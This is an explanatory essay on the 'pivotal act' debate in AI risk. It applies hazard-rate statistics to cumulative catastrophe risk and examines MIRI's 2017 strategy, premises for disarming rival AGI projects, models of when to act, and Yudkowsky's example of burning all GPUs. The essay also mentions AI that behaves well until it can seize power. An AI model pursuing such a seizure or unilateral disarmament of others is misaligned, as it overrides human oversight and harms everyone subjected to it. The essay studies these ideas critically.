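# Pivotal acts and the argument from continuing AI risk

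## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and the idea of a pivotal act

In the debate about the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Most writers use the phrase to mean that a single company, government or research project builds a safe and very powerful AI first, then uses it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. The usual example is an AI that destroys the chips on which rival systems run.

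Supporters of a pivotal act argue that if many groups can build an AI able to destroy the world, and nothing stops them, then every year brings some chance that one of them will do it, and the total risk grows over time. They conclude that somebody has to end the danger, because humanity cannot live with it indefinitely. Critics reply that planning a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous, and that many institutions working together should end the danger instead. Both sides rely on claims about how risk accumulates, which basic survival statistics can help assess.

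Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Burden et al. (2023) define an aligned system broadly, as one that behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The debate about pivotal acts mostly concerns a weaker sense of alignment, in which an AI reliably does what its operators intend, without catastrophic side effects. An AI can be aligned in this sense even if its operators' intentions are bad.

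The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit, used the phrase in a fundraising post. In MIRI's account, a "stable period" follows, in which people can work out without time pressure what they want the long-run future to be. Solving the alignment problem would not by itself end the acute risk period, since a careless or hostile group could ignore the solution and build an unaligned system.

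MIRI's post and Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the encyclopedia page where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defined that term, do not contain the phrase "hazard rate", so stating their argument in terms of hazard rates is a reconstruction. The phrase comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper on whether faster technological progress endangers civilization, applies it to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

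### From a yearly hazard to a cumulative risk

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Human mortality illustrates why the condition matters. A newborn is unlikely to die at age 100, because few people live that long, but the hazard rate at 100 is very high, because people who reach that age often die within the year.

Hazard rates can follow different patterns over time. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an essay that applies these ideas to humanity as a whole, describes a person's hazard of death as a constant part plus a part that grows exponentially with age. It also cites "van Valen's law", under which the normal extinction rate of species stays constant. The essay suggests that humanity's hazard has been rising lately as people invent dangerous new technologies.

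To get from the hazard rate to the chance of survival, cut the time into short slices. The chance of getting through one slice of length Δt is about 1 − hΔt, and the chance of getting through all the slices is the product of these numbers. As the slices shrink, the product approaches an exponential:

S(t) = exp(−∫h dt)

S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It equals e (about 2.718) raised to the negative of the total hazard accumulated from now until t. The cumulative risk is the remainder, 1 − S(t).

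A hazard rate is a rate, not a probability, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) notes. A hazard of 5 percent a year gives a probability of about 4.9 percent over one year, and the gap widens as the hazard grows. The phrase "cumulative risk" can also cause confusion, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it for the integral of the hazard in the formula, which can exceed 1 and so cannot be a probability. The usual name in statistics, "cumulative hazard", is less likely to mislead.

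Take a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, a number that serves only for illustration. After 10 years the summed hazard is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The chance of survival is e to the power −0.5, or about 61 percent, which leaves a cumulative risk of about 39 percent. After 50 years the summed hazard is 2.5, survival has dropped to about 8 percent, and the cumulative risk is about 92 percent. (Simple addition of the yearly figures would give 250 percent, which is meaningless.)

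At 5 percent a year, the cumulative risk over ten years is nearly the same whether the danger is continuous or falls on one date each year. If the 5 percent chance of catastrophe comes every New Year's Day, the probability of surviving ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, so the cumulative risk is 40 percent, compared with 39 percent in the continuous case. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) combines the two cases in one formula, with an exponential for hazard that accumulates continuously and a product for losses that fall on fixed dates.

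*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a constant hazard as "memory-less", meaning that the chance of surviving the next ten years is the same however many years have already passed safely. No other kind of hazard has this property. Under a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, a century without a catastrophe would be very unlikely, and if it happened, the people alive at the end would face the same risk as those alive at the start.

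Suppose the hazard instead starts at 5 percent a year and falls by a tenth each year. The sum 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + … approaches 0.5, so the cumulative risk levels off at about 39 percent. This equals the risk over the first ten years with a constant hazard. About 28 of the 39 percentage points fall in the first decade.

### When catastrophe is certain in the end

These two examples illustrate the general result that catastrophe is eventually certain exactly when the summed hazard is infinite. If the sum is finite, there is some chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, roughly, that long-run survival requires the world to be on track to keep growing safer. They also point out that if the hazard depends on the state of technology, freezing technology at a dangerous level keeps the hazard constant, and a constant hazard, however small, makes the chance of survival zero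 in the long run.

A hazard that never declines therefore makes catastrophe certain, but a declining hazard can too. Suppose the hazard starts at 5 percent a year and falls like 1/t, so that it is half as large after one year, a tenth as large after nine years and a hundredth as large after 99. This hazard shrinks toward zero, but its sum grows without limit (as the logarithm of the elapsed time), so catastrophe is still certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work with hazards that follow a power of time, and for these the sum is finite only if the hazard declines more steeply than 1/t.

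The table gives the cumulative risk in the three cases.

| Time elapsed | Constant 5% a year | Starts at 5%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 5%, falls like 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| 50 years | 92% | 39% | 18% |
| 100 years | 99% | 39% | 21% |
| 1 million years | about 100% | 39% | 50% |
| Forever | 100% | 39% | 100% |

The last two columns show that whether catastrophe is eventually certain can be a poor guide to the risk over shorter periods. Under the 1/t hazard, catastrophe is certain, but its probability takes about a million years to reach 50 percent. Under the hazard that falls by a tenth each year, catastrophe is avoidable, yet the cumulative risk is higher than under the 1/t hazard for roughly the first 22,000 years. Natural disasters are a real example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard of human extinction is below one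 in 870,000 per year. At exactly that rate, the risk over the next ten thousand years would be about 1 percent. Extinction would still be certain in the long run, but nobody proposes drastic action for that reason.

Proving that the sum is infinite or finite would therefore not settle whether anyone should attempt something as drastic as a pivotal act. Most people would find a 39 percent chance of losing everything intolerable, even if it never rose to 40. The decision depends on how large the hazard is over the coming years and decades, how fast it would fall without the act, and what the act itself would risk.

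When the hazard is uncertain, projecting the average estimate of yearly risk forward as a constant overstates the long-run total. Suppose experts are evenly split between a hazard of 10 percent a year and a hazard of zero. The average is 5 percent, the same as in the first example, but the cumulative risk after ten years is about 32 percent rather than the 39 percent that a constant 5 percent hazard would give. It can never exceed 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the hazard is zero. Each safe year is also evidence that the hazard is zero, so after ten of them the average estimate would have dropped from 5 percent to about 2.7 percent, even if nothing had been done to reduce the risk.

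### State risks and transition risks

All these sums assume that danger accrues with time, which isn't true of every danger. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk (Bostrom called it a "step risk") comes from passing from one condition to another, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the passage takes.

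There is always a reason to get out of a state risk quickly, but there is no general presumption for speed or delay with a transition risk. In the formula, a state risk adds to the integral for as long as it lasts, while a transition risk with probability p multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − p once.

EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides from January 2025 likewise list building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" among transition risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has since compared developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.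 The operation is a one-time risk, but the patient also runs a risk by delaying it.

The argument for a pivotal act depends on AI being a state risk as well as a transition risk, at least for a while. A single launch of an untested AGI is a transition risk. But if any capable group may launch one, and new groups keep joining, the repeated one-time risks behave like a hazard rate. For example, two launches a year, each with an independent 2.5 percent chance of disaster, carry a combined risk of roughly 5 percent a year.

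That sum depends heavily on the risks being independent. If all the groups use much the same methods, their risks may be correlated, so that either the methods are sound and every launch goes well, or they are flawed and the first launch ends in catastrophe. In that case the total risk stays close to that of a single launch, and stopping the later ones would gain little. If the groups differ widely in skill and caution, or if later systems are more powerful than earlier ones, a safe first launch is poor evidence that the tenth will be safe, and the total risk keeps rising. The argument for a pivotal act assumes something like this second case.

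A pivotal act would be a transition risk taken to end a state risk, so the two risks can be roughly compared. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, an act with a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe lowers the probability of survival as much as four and a half years of waiting. By this comparison, the act would improve the odds of survival if the hazard would otherwise persist for decades, but worsen them if the hazard would fade within three years anyway. The comparison assumes that the act eliminates the hazard if it succeeds and that preparing for it does not raise the hazard beforehand, and critics dispute both assumptions.

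### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Existential catastrophes are the opposite, making a large negative difference over the same timescale. The standard is deliberately strict. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market wouldn't meet it, because none of these would change the danger from AI.

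The page's candidates for pivotal acts include raising human intelligence enough that the smartest enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. They also include several uses of a task-directed AGI, which is built to carry out limited tasks for its operators rather than pursue open-ended goals. One such use is preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily. The page treats a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The definition is wider than the usual picture of one actor disarming all the others, because it requires neither force nor AI.

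Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are catastrophic ones, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues through any number of ordinary cards until an ace appears or a special card stops the game. A joker that prevents any ace from being drawn would matter enormously, for good or ill. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would hardly matter.

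This is close to a hazard model, except that a good outcome can also end the game. Suppose catastrophe arrives at a constant rate b and a lasting good outcome at a constant rate r. The chance that catastrophe comes first is then b/(b + r). If both rates are 5 percent a year, the chance is one half, and catastrophe is certain only if r is zero. Slowing everything down lowers b and r in the same proportion and leaves the fraction unchanged, which is why the speed of the dealing matters so little on Arbital's account.

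Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people should take care not to stretch. He worried that when someone showed that a favorite project wouldn't do much about existential risk, its defenders would answer that it was still relevant by some indirect route. The page gives the example of a funder who offers grants for AI safety and attracts papers on unemployment among truck drivers. Unemployment could slow growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostility could make an arms race harder to prevent. Each link is defensible, but the project is only one of thousands of small contributions to a large common pool. Yudkowsky objects that nearly anything would count as relevant by this standard, including the work academics would have done anyway.

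For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed so that they could work on alignment. They might still fail, but he counts the event as pivotal because it would change what success mainly depends on.

The meaning of "pivotal act" broadened over time. By late 2021, according to Arbital, researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by settling a win or by drastically raising its probability. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the forum writer Raemon complained that people had picked up the phrase from context and were applying it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A reader replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second project will secure a good outcome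 provided that humanity survives six years after AGI arrives. Raemon agreed, but added that the people he had in mind usually had no such project.

Not everyone accepted Yudkowsky's right to define "pivotal act". One commenter guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital reports were about half a dozen people in MIRI's office, and decided to keep using the term as others did. Another wanted to drop the term because he thought it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people to look for heroic interventions. He argued that the safety of complex systems mostly comes from many layers of defense, as in a nuclear power plant, where each layer stops some failures from spreading. A defender of the term replied that AGI has no real precedent, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without some major deliberate step.

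Under the formula, each of them is partly right. Suppose ten separate measures each cut the hazard by a fifth, and none is close to pivotal. Together they reduce a hazard of 5 percent a year to about 0.5 percent, and the risk over 50 years falls from 92 percent to about 24 percent. But if the hazard then stays at 0.5 percent, its sum over all future years is still infinite, so something further has to bring it down.

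## MIRI's 2017 strategy and the argument for ending the risk period

In the December 2017 fundraising post that described the acute risk period, MIRI also explained how it thought the world might reach a good long-run future. It worked backward through eight steps, starting from the outcome it wanted, asking what the most likely way of getting there was, and repeating the question for each answer until it reached something people could do right away.

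### The eight steps

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about.
2. Before that comes a stable period, in which people gain the knowledge and judgment they need for such a decision.
3. Before the stable period can begin, the acute risk period has to end.
4. To end it, somebody needs a "risk-mitigating technology".
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have task-directed AGI systems develop it.
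6. For this, somebody has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period.
7. Two things would explain success in building one: a well-run project with a technological lead, and developers who understand in detail how their system works.
8. For developers to have that understanding, leading researchers must steer early on toward designs that are relatively easy to understand and align.

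MIRI wanted to end the danger from AGI before anyone made irreversible decisions about the long-run future. It thought people could say very little with confidence about what the best future would be, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. As long as AGI might destroy the world within a few decades, people would have to make those decisions under time pressure.

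MIRI thought that several future technologies could end the acute risk period. It didn't name the others, but it expected AGI to arrive first. The builder might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration. If early AGI systems could be used safely at all, MIRI expected that a project could safely automate a "reasonably small set" of science and engineering tasks that would be enough to end the risk period.

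It was much more specific about the project. An "operationally adequate" project would have strong security, private research, enough resources, a heavy priority on alignment, "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". A member of MIRI explained the last two in the comments on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a forum post about the chain. Trustworthy command meant that everyone in charge understood how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical training could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abort the project. Commitment to the common good included "moral humility", which meant not rushing to carry out every idea that sounded good to the people in charge. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

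Step 7 also demands that developers understand their system well enough to account for what all its AGI-level computation is doing, much as security experts can explain why a well-designed program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to allow this after the fact without delays of several years. It aimed its own research at step 8, hoping to clear up confusions about reasoning and decision-making and help developers choose better designs.

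### What MIRI was and was not claiming

*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the eight steps described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. Some readers had mistaken them for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was not trying to develop AGI.

Other readers mistook "minimal aligned AGI" for "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible. MIRI meant that developers should make alignment their top priority and also give the system no more capabilities than the job requires, because each extra capability has to be aligned and can fail. Limiting capabilities was not meant to replace safety work, and a good plan should still work, or fail harmlessly, if the system turned out much smarter than its developers intended.

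One commenter asked about running an imperfectly safe system at a scale small enough for it to behave well. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this for its first AGI would probably be "in a really bad state". According to the reply, a promising design wouldn't look for solutions to problems its operators didn't want solved, and developers should avoid a system that looked for them and failed only because it had too little hardware.

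The chain is a forecast that assumes a good outcome, so it doesn't show that anyone should follow the path it describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 worlds like ours. In 90 of them somebody attempts a pivotal act, and 9 of these turn out well. In the other 10 nobody attempts one, and 2 turn out well. A pivotal act is then by far the most likely explanation of a good outcome, since it accounts for 9 of the 11. But only 10 percent of the worlds with an attempt turn out well, compared with 20 percent of those without one. Turning MIRI's forecast into a recommendation requires further premises about what happens if people attempt a pivotal act and what happens if they don't.

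### The argument in six premises

The recommendation can take the following form.

1. Other groups will remain able to build unaligned AGI, and the resulting hazard will not fall far enough by itself.
2. Only action that uses AGI can end the hazard in time.
3. The first aligned AGI will be able to end it.
4. If the group that has this AGI does not end the hazard, nobody else will.
5. Ending the hazard this way is less risky than waiting.
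6. Ending it this way is morally permissible.

The conclusion is that the group with the first aligned AGI should use it to end the hazard. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and critic of pivotal acts, later gave a shorter, three-step version of the argument to rebut it.

MIRI states only part of this argument. It supports the premise of a persistent hazard conditionally, by considering what follows if AGI carries "a significant chance" of existential catastrophe over the next few decades. It doesn't claim that this chance would stay the same from year to year. It comes closest to asserting the claims about AGI, since it expected AGI to be the most likely means of ending the risk period and an early, safely usable system to be enough. The argument also needs the last three premises, which aren't in MIRI's post.

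The word "only" in the premise about AGI is also stronger than MIRI's wording. In a footnote to its post, MIRI mentions other paths to good outcomes, which it considers less likely but still likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, had already identified four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project empowered by AI (as in MIRI's chain), and some other decisive technological advantage. International coordination doesn't obviously require AGI, and MIRI has since turned to promoting an international halt.

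Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* sets two conditions for any alternative to aligned AI. It must be easier or safer than the easiest version of the alignment problem whose solution would still be pivotal, and it must open "a clear path to victory". For example, suppose researchers lock an AI inside several layers of simulation and let it only prove theorems, while a separate program reports only whether each proof is correct. This might well be safer than an AGI that acts in the world. But according to Arbital, there is no apparent theorem whose proof would let anyone save the world, so the proposal fails the second condition.

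The claim that the first aligned AGI could end the risk period faces an objection. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, argues that AGI will proliferate unless somebody performs a pivotal act. If it did, those who had AGI would face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to attack even though all would be better off at peace, and whoever attacked first would probably win. The essay also says that a pivotal act would be difficult if AI improved slowly. One commenter objected that the last two claims conflict, because if the first attack wins, that attack is itself the pivotal act and can't have been very difficult.

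The objection is good, but it assumes that winning an attack and performing a pivotal act are equally hard. An attacker who doesn't care how many people die has more options than a group that wants to disarm its rivals without killing anyone. A ruthless actor might therefore be able to carry out a first strike even if a decent one couldn't perform a pivotal act.

The argument assumes that nobody else will act, and the risk added by the first group holding back depends on that assumption. If another careful project would end the danger a year later, holding back exposes the world to only one extra year of hazard, but if the first group's opportunity is the last, the world faces all the hazard still to come. MIRI's doubt that any adequate project existed in 2017 is some reason to expect few later opportunities, but it is also a reason to doubt that the first group would be adequate.

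Even a pivotal act that was certain to work might not be permissible, because it would leave one group with enormous power over everyone else. Arbital lists "moral hazards in AGI development" among the problems to solve, with the example of owners who use an AGI to declare themselves "God-Emperor". MIRI's conditions about command and humility describe the kind of project that might resist this temptation, but they don't establish what would give such a project the right to disarm others without their consent.

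### Would the hazard persist?

Dewey states the case for a persistent hazard most directly. He argues that if each AI project carries some existential risk from "fast takeoff", a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities, humanity's chances of survival will "decay exponentially" until the risk period ends. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published earlier that year, listed Dewey's paper among existing writings on topics MIRI planned to cover.

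The probability of survival decays at a steady exponential rate only if projects keep coming equally often and stay equally dangerous. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of destroying the world, the probability of surviving 20 of them is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero as more follow. If developers instead learn from each project, so that every new one is a fifth less dangerous than the last, the total risk levels off at about 22 percent, however many projects follow. Dewey's conclusion therefore holds only if something keeps the later projects dangerous.

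Growth in the number of capable groups could do this. If the number of groups doubles every two years while the yearly risk from each one halves every two years, the total risk stays constant. If the risk from each group takes three years to halve, the total rises by about 12 percent a year, even though every group is becoming more careful. The average developer's progress on safety can therefore be a misleading guide to global risk.

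New entrants may also be less careful than the pioneers. As methods become cheaper, groups with less money and expertise can build systems that once needed a leading laboratory. Dewey warned that many projects might be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution to the "control problem" of keeping a powerful AI under control. If a careful project is a year ahead of its closest rival but needs two years to align its system, a rival that skips the safety work can launch first. This is why MIRI asked for a lead large enough to leave time for safety work.

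It is uncertain how long such a lead would last. Yudkowsky has guessed that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a passage in which he imagines somebody stopping FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, and another group, perhaps an open-source collaboration, destroying the world a year later. If he is right, a pivotal act would have to stop all the groups close behind the leader, since stopping one would delay disaster only briefly.

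Open-weight models could shorten the lead further. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify it. Nobody can reliably withdraw the copies. If an open-weight model ever became capable enough to destroy the world, the danger could come from anyone running it, not only from the few companies able to build it.

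The distance between open-weight models and the leaders matters less than it may appear to, because followers become dangerous once they reach the level at which an unaligned system could cause a catastrophe, even if they never catch up with the leader. If the leader passes that level today and followers are always a year behind, they become dangerous next year. A leader with much better technology could perhaps defend against them, so the size of its advantage in capability matters as well as the number of months.

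Solving alignment wouldn't necessarily end the hazard either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGIs will be aligned in the sense of following orders. Some people could then order their systems to attack while others hoped for peace, which might lead to extinction or a permanent dystopia. The hazard would come from the people giving the orders, and more reliable systems would also carry out malicious orders more reliably.

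There are also good reasons to expect the hazard to fall, and the most obvious is commercial. Customers want AI systems that do what they ask, and developers can't sell a system that wrecks its users' work, so at least some alignment research pays for itself. If safe methods also turned out to be the most effective, even careless groups would copy them. The commercial incentive is weaker for failures that customers never see. A system might behave well in every product and become dangerous only when it could seize power, and sales would give its developer little warning.

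Aligned systems might also protect the world without disarming anybody. They could find and repair weaknesses in software, watch for signs of an attack, speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how unaligned systems fail. They could also take up the money, hardware and other resources that an unaligned AI would need to grow quickly. Each of these would lower the chance that a given launch ends in catastrophe. But defenses have to improve at least as fast as the systems they defend against, and some attacks may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

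Wealth could also help. Bostrom summarizes work by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can already invent technologies that might destroy it but is still too poor to spend much on protection. If so, faster growth could raise near-term risk but improve the odds of long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period. Governments might also intervene before then. Dewey thought they would have the incentives and ability to reduce the risk from fast takeoff.

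MIRI's view of timing weakened one reason for expecting the hazard to grow. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI said it had become more confident that AGI would arrive before 2035, though it still gave medium-to-high probability to a later date. It concluded that fewer important new players would enter the field before AGI and that the existing ones would have more influence. An agreement is easier to reach with fewer players. But the argument for a pivotal act mostly concerns the period after AGI, when imitation may be easier.

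The argument requires only that the hazard stay high long enough for the remaining risk to exceed the risk of the pivotal act. The hazard doesn't have to stay constant, and none of these considerations shows that it would. If it starts at 5 percent a year and halves every two years, the total risk over all future time is about 13 percent, so a pivotal act would improve the odds only if it had less than a 13 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the same hazard halved every ten years, the total risk would be about 51 percent, and a much more dangerous act could be worth attempting.

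### Good endings as well as bad ones

A hazard can also end because something good happens first. In Arbital's card analogy, the dealing continues until a red ace (a good superintelligence) or a black ace (a catastrophic one) appears. According to Arbital, one of them should eventually appear, because superintelligence and extinction are the only stable states for intelligent life that began on Earth. Arbital also predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI would keep its goals, so a bad superintelligence would stay bad.

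Arbital uses the deck analogy to answer people who think AGI won't be built because consumers would rather have voice-operated assistants. Companies may well build the assistants first, but that doesn't prevent anybody from building an AGI later, so an assistant is just another ordinary card and the dealing continues.

If the risk period has constant yearly rates b of ending in catastrophe and r of ending well, the chance of eventual catastrophe is b/(b + r). That chance is 50 percent if both rates are 5 percent a year, and 25 percent if r rises to 15 percent.

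The chance that catastrophe has happened by time t is

b/(b + r) × (1 − exp(−(b + r)t))

The first factor is the share of endings that are bad, and the second is the chance that the process has ended by then. The table applies the formula to a catastrophe rate of 5 percent a year.

| Time elapsed | No good endings | Good endings at 5% a year | Good endings at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 32% | 22% |
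| 50 years | 92% | 50% | 25% |
| Forever | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The possibility that the risk period ends well makes little difference at the very start, because there has been little time for that to happen. It matters a great deal later, because a good ending prevents the catastrophes that would otherwise have followed. Anyone who extends a yearly risk of catastrophe over a century without allowing for good endings is assuming that humanity will never get out of danger by any other route.

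The formula also shows how risky a pivotal act can be before it is worse than never acting. Suppose the group can act now, with a probability a of catastrophe, or never act. If it never acts, the chance of eventual catastrophe is b/(b + r), so acting is better only if a is lower. With both rates at 5 percent, the act must have less than a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If r is 15 percent instead, the limit drops to 25 percent. People who are optimistic about other routes to safety should therefore demand a safer act.

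In MIRI's picture, the first aligned AGI would be closer to a card that removes the black aces for a while, giving people time to look for a red ace, than to the red ace itself. Arbital makes the same point about a task-directed AGI, which could prevent later projects from destroying the world even though it was only narrowly aligned and couldn't solve the whole problem.

A pause that slows everything equally leaves the chance of eventual catastrophe, b/(b + r), unchanged, but one that slows catastrophe more than good endings lowers it. Suppose both rates start at 5 percent a year. A measure that cuts the catastrophe rate to 0.5 percent and halves the rate of good endings to 2.5 percent lowers the chance of eventual catastrophe from 50 percent to about 17 percent. It delays the good outcome but makes it much more likely. The same calculation applies to a pivotal act, a treaty or a set of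 smaller safety measures, because the formula depends only on the resulting rates.

### When to act

If all six premises are true, the group with the first aligned AGI would have a duty to end the hazard, but not necessarily at once. It might have a better chance of succeeding after more work on safety.

Let a(t) be the chance that an act ends in catastrophe if the group attempts it at time t. Suppose that this chance falls as the group works on safety, that other actors create a constant hazard h in the meantime, and that a successful act ends the hazard for good. Leave other good endings aside for the moment. For things to turn out well, the world has to survive until t and the act then has to work, so the overall probability of success is

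P(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − a(t))

Waiting a little longer makes the act safer. It also gives other actors more time to destroy the world, which costs something only in the cases where the act would have worked. Waiting therefore improves the overall odds as long as

−a′(t) > h(1 − a(t))

Here a′(t) is the yearly rate at which a(t) changes. It is negative while the act is getting safer, so the left side is how much the act's risk falls per year. The right side is the yearly hazard from others multiplied by the chance that the act would succeed.

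For illustration, let a(t) = 0.5·exp(−0.5t). The risk of the act is then 50 percent today, about 30 percent in a year and about 18 percent in two years. With h at 10 percent a year, waiting raises the probability of success until the risk of the act has dropped to one in six, which takes about 2.2 years. Acting at that point gives a 67 percent probability of success, accounting for the chance that the world doesn't survive the wait, compared with 50 percent for acting immediately.

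The best delay depends strongly on the hazard. The next table keeps the same a(t) and varies h.

| Hazard from others | Best time to act | Risk of the act at that time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 6.5 years | 2% | 92% |
| 5% a year | 3.4 years | 9% | 77% |
| 10% a year | 2.2 years | 17% | 67% |
| 30% a year | 7 months | 38% | 53% |
| 50% a year | now | 50% | 50% |

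Immediate action is best only if the hazard is at least 50 percent a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real a(t) or h. But they show that even a 10 percent yearly hazard, which most people would consider appalling, can leave time to make a dangerous act safer.

Bostrom describes a similar rule from a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to act is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In Bostrom's own models, both very fast and very slow safety progress favor acting early, because a short wait is enough when progress is fast and waiting achieves little when it is slow. The example shows the same pattern. If h is 10 percent, raising the 0.5 in the exponent to 5 shortens the best delay from 2.2 years to about 8 months, and lowering it to 0.05 makes acting now the best choice.

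Bostrom considered when to launch superintelligence for the benefit of people already alive, so his recommended dates don't carry over to a pivotal act. In his models, the main harm from waiting is that people keep dying of age and disease. Long delays do a lot of harm because nearly everyone alive now would otherwise die within a century. A group worried about rival AGI projects would have to replace ordinary mortality in the models with the risk from those projects.

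Bostrom's account of how safety improves is more directly useful. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and theories. Once they have the real system, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under this pattern, a group with the first aligned AGI would gain most from its first months of waiting and much less from waiting longer.

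A fixed date is also a crude policy, because the group would learn more about its system while it waited. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Tests can help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. MIRI's demand that technical leaders be able to abort a project even if managers object would help ensure this.

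A secure lead further reduces the risk of waiting. Suppose nobody else can build a dangerous AGI for the first year, and the hazard is 10 percent a year after that. The best time to act in the example is still 2.2 years from now, but the chance of success rises from 67 to 74 percent because the first year of waiting carries no hazard. If the hazard jumps to about 22 percent a year or more when the lead ends, the group should act at the end of the first year. Fast imitation can thus create something close to a deadline at the end of the lead.

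The possibility of other good endings is another reason to wait. If catastrophes and good endings each arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year while the group waits, the best delay grows to about 2.5 years, and the overall chance of a good outcome rises to 72 percent, partly because somebody else may solve the problem first.

The model treats every failed act as a catastrophe. An attempt might instead fail harmlessly and leave the group able to try again, or its failure might alert rivals and make them more dangerous. The model also assumes that the plan to act does not affect the hazard beforehand. According to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a laboratory that intends to burn the world's AI chips will frighten other laboratories and make them more desperate to get there first. If this doubled the hazard in the example from 10 to 20 percent a year, the best delay would fall from 2.2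 years to about 1.1, and the chance of success would drop from 67 to 57 percent before the group acted.

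## Destroying the world's AI chips: what an act would have to achieve

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run large AI systems. He used it in 2022, in a long list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone, and said there that he did not advocate it. He meant the example to show how much power a pivotal act requires, and estimated that an AI able to find and destroy every GPU on Earth would be slightly more powerful than necessary.

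Yudkowsky had two reasons for choosing an act he wouldn't carry out. Whatever destroyed the chips would have to work worldwide without harming people or vital infrastructure, which makes this act harder to align than a pivotal act needs to be. He also believed every pivotal act he knew of lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably propose in public. If the idea of burning GPUs outraged somebody, he could truthfully say he didn't plan to do it. He said he had an easier act in mind that would cause the same outrage, but he didn't name it, so outsiders can't check how much easier it is.

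Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how a proposal could help align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail because the system they concern is either too weak to do this or strong enough but not easy to align.

His standard for success is low. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all the difficulty is in getting the risk of extinction below near certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably reduce it to under 5 percent with slightly more effort. If he is right, the risk of the act, a(t), would stay close to 1 while a group worked on safety, then drop quickly once the group solved the main problem. A group that hadn't solved it would therefore gain little from waiting a few more months.

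### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act exists

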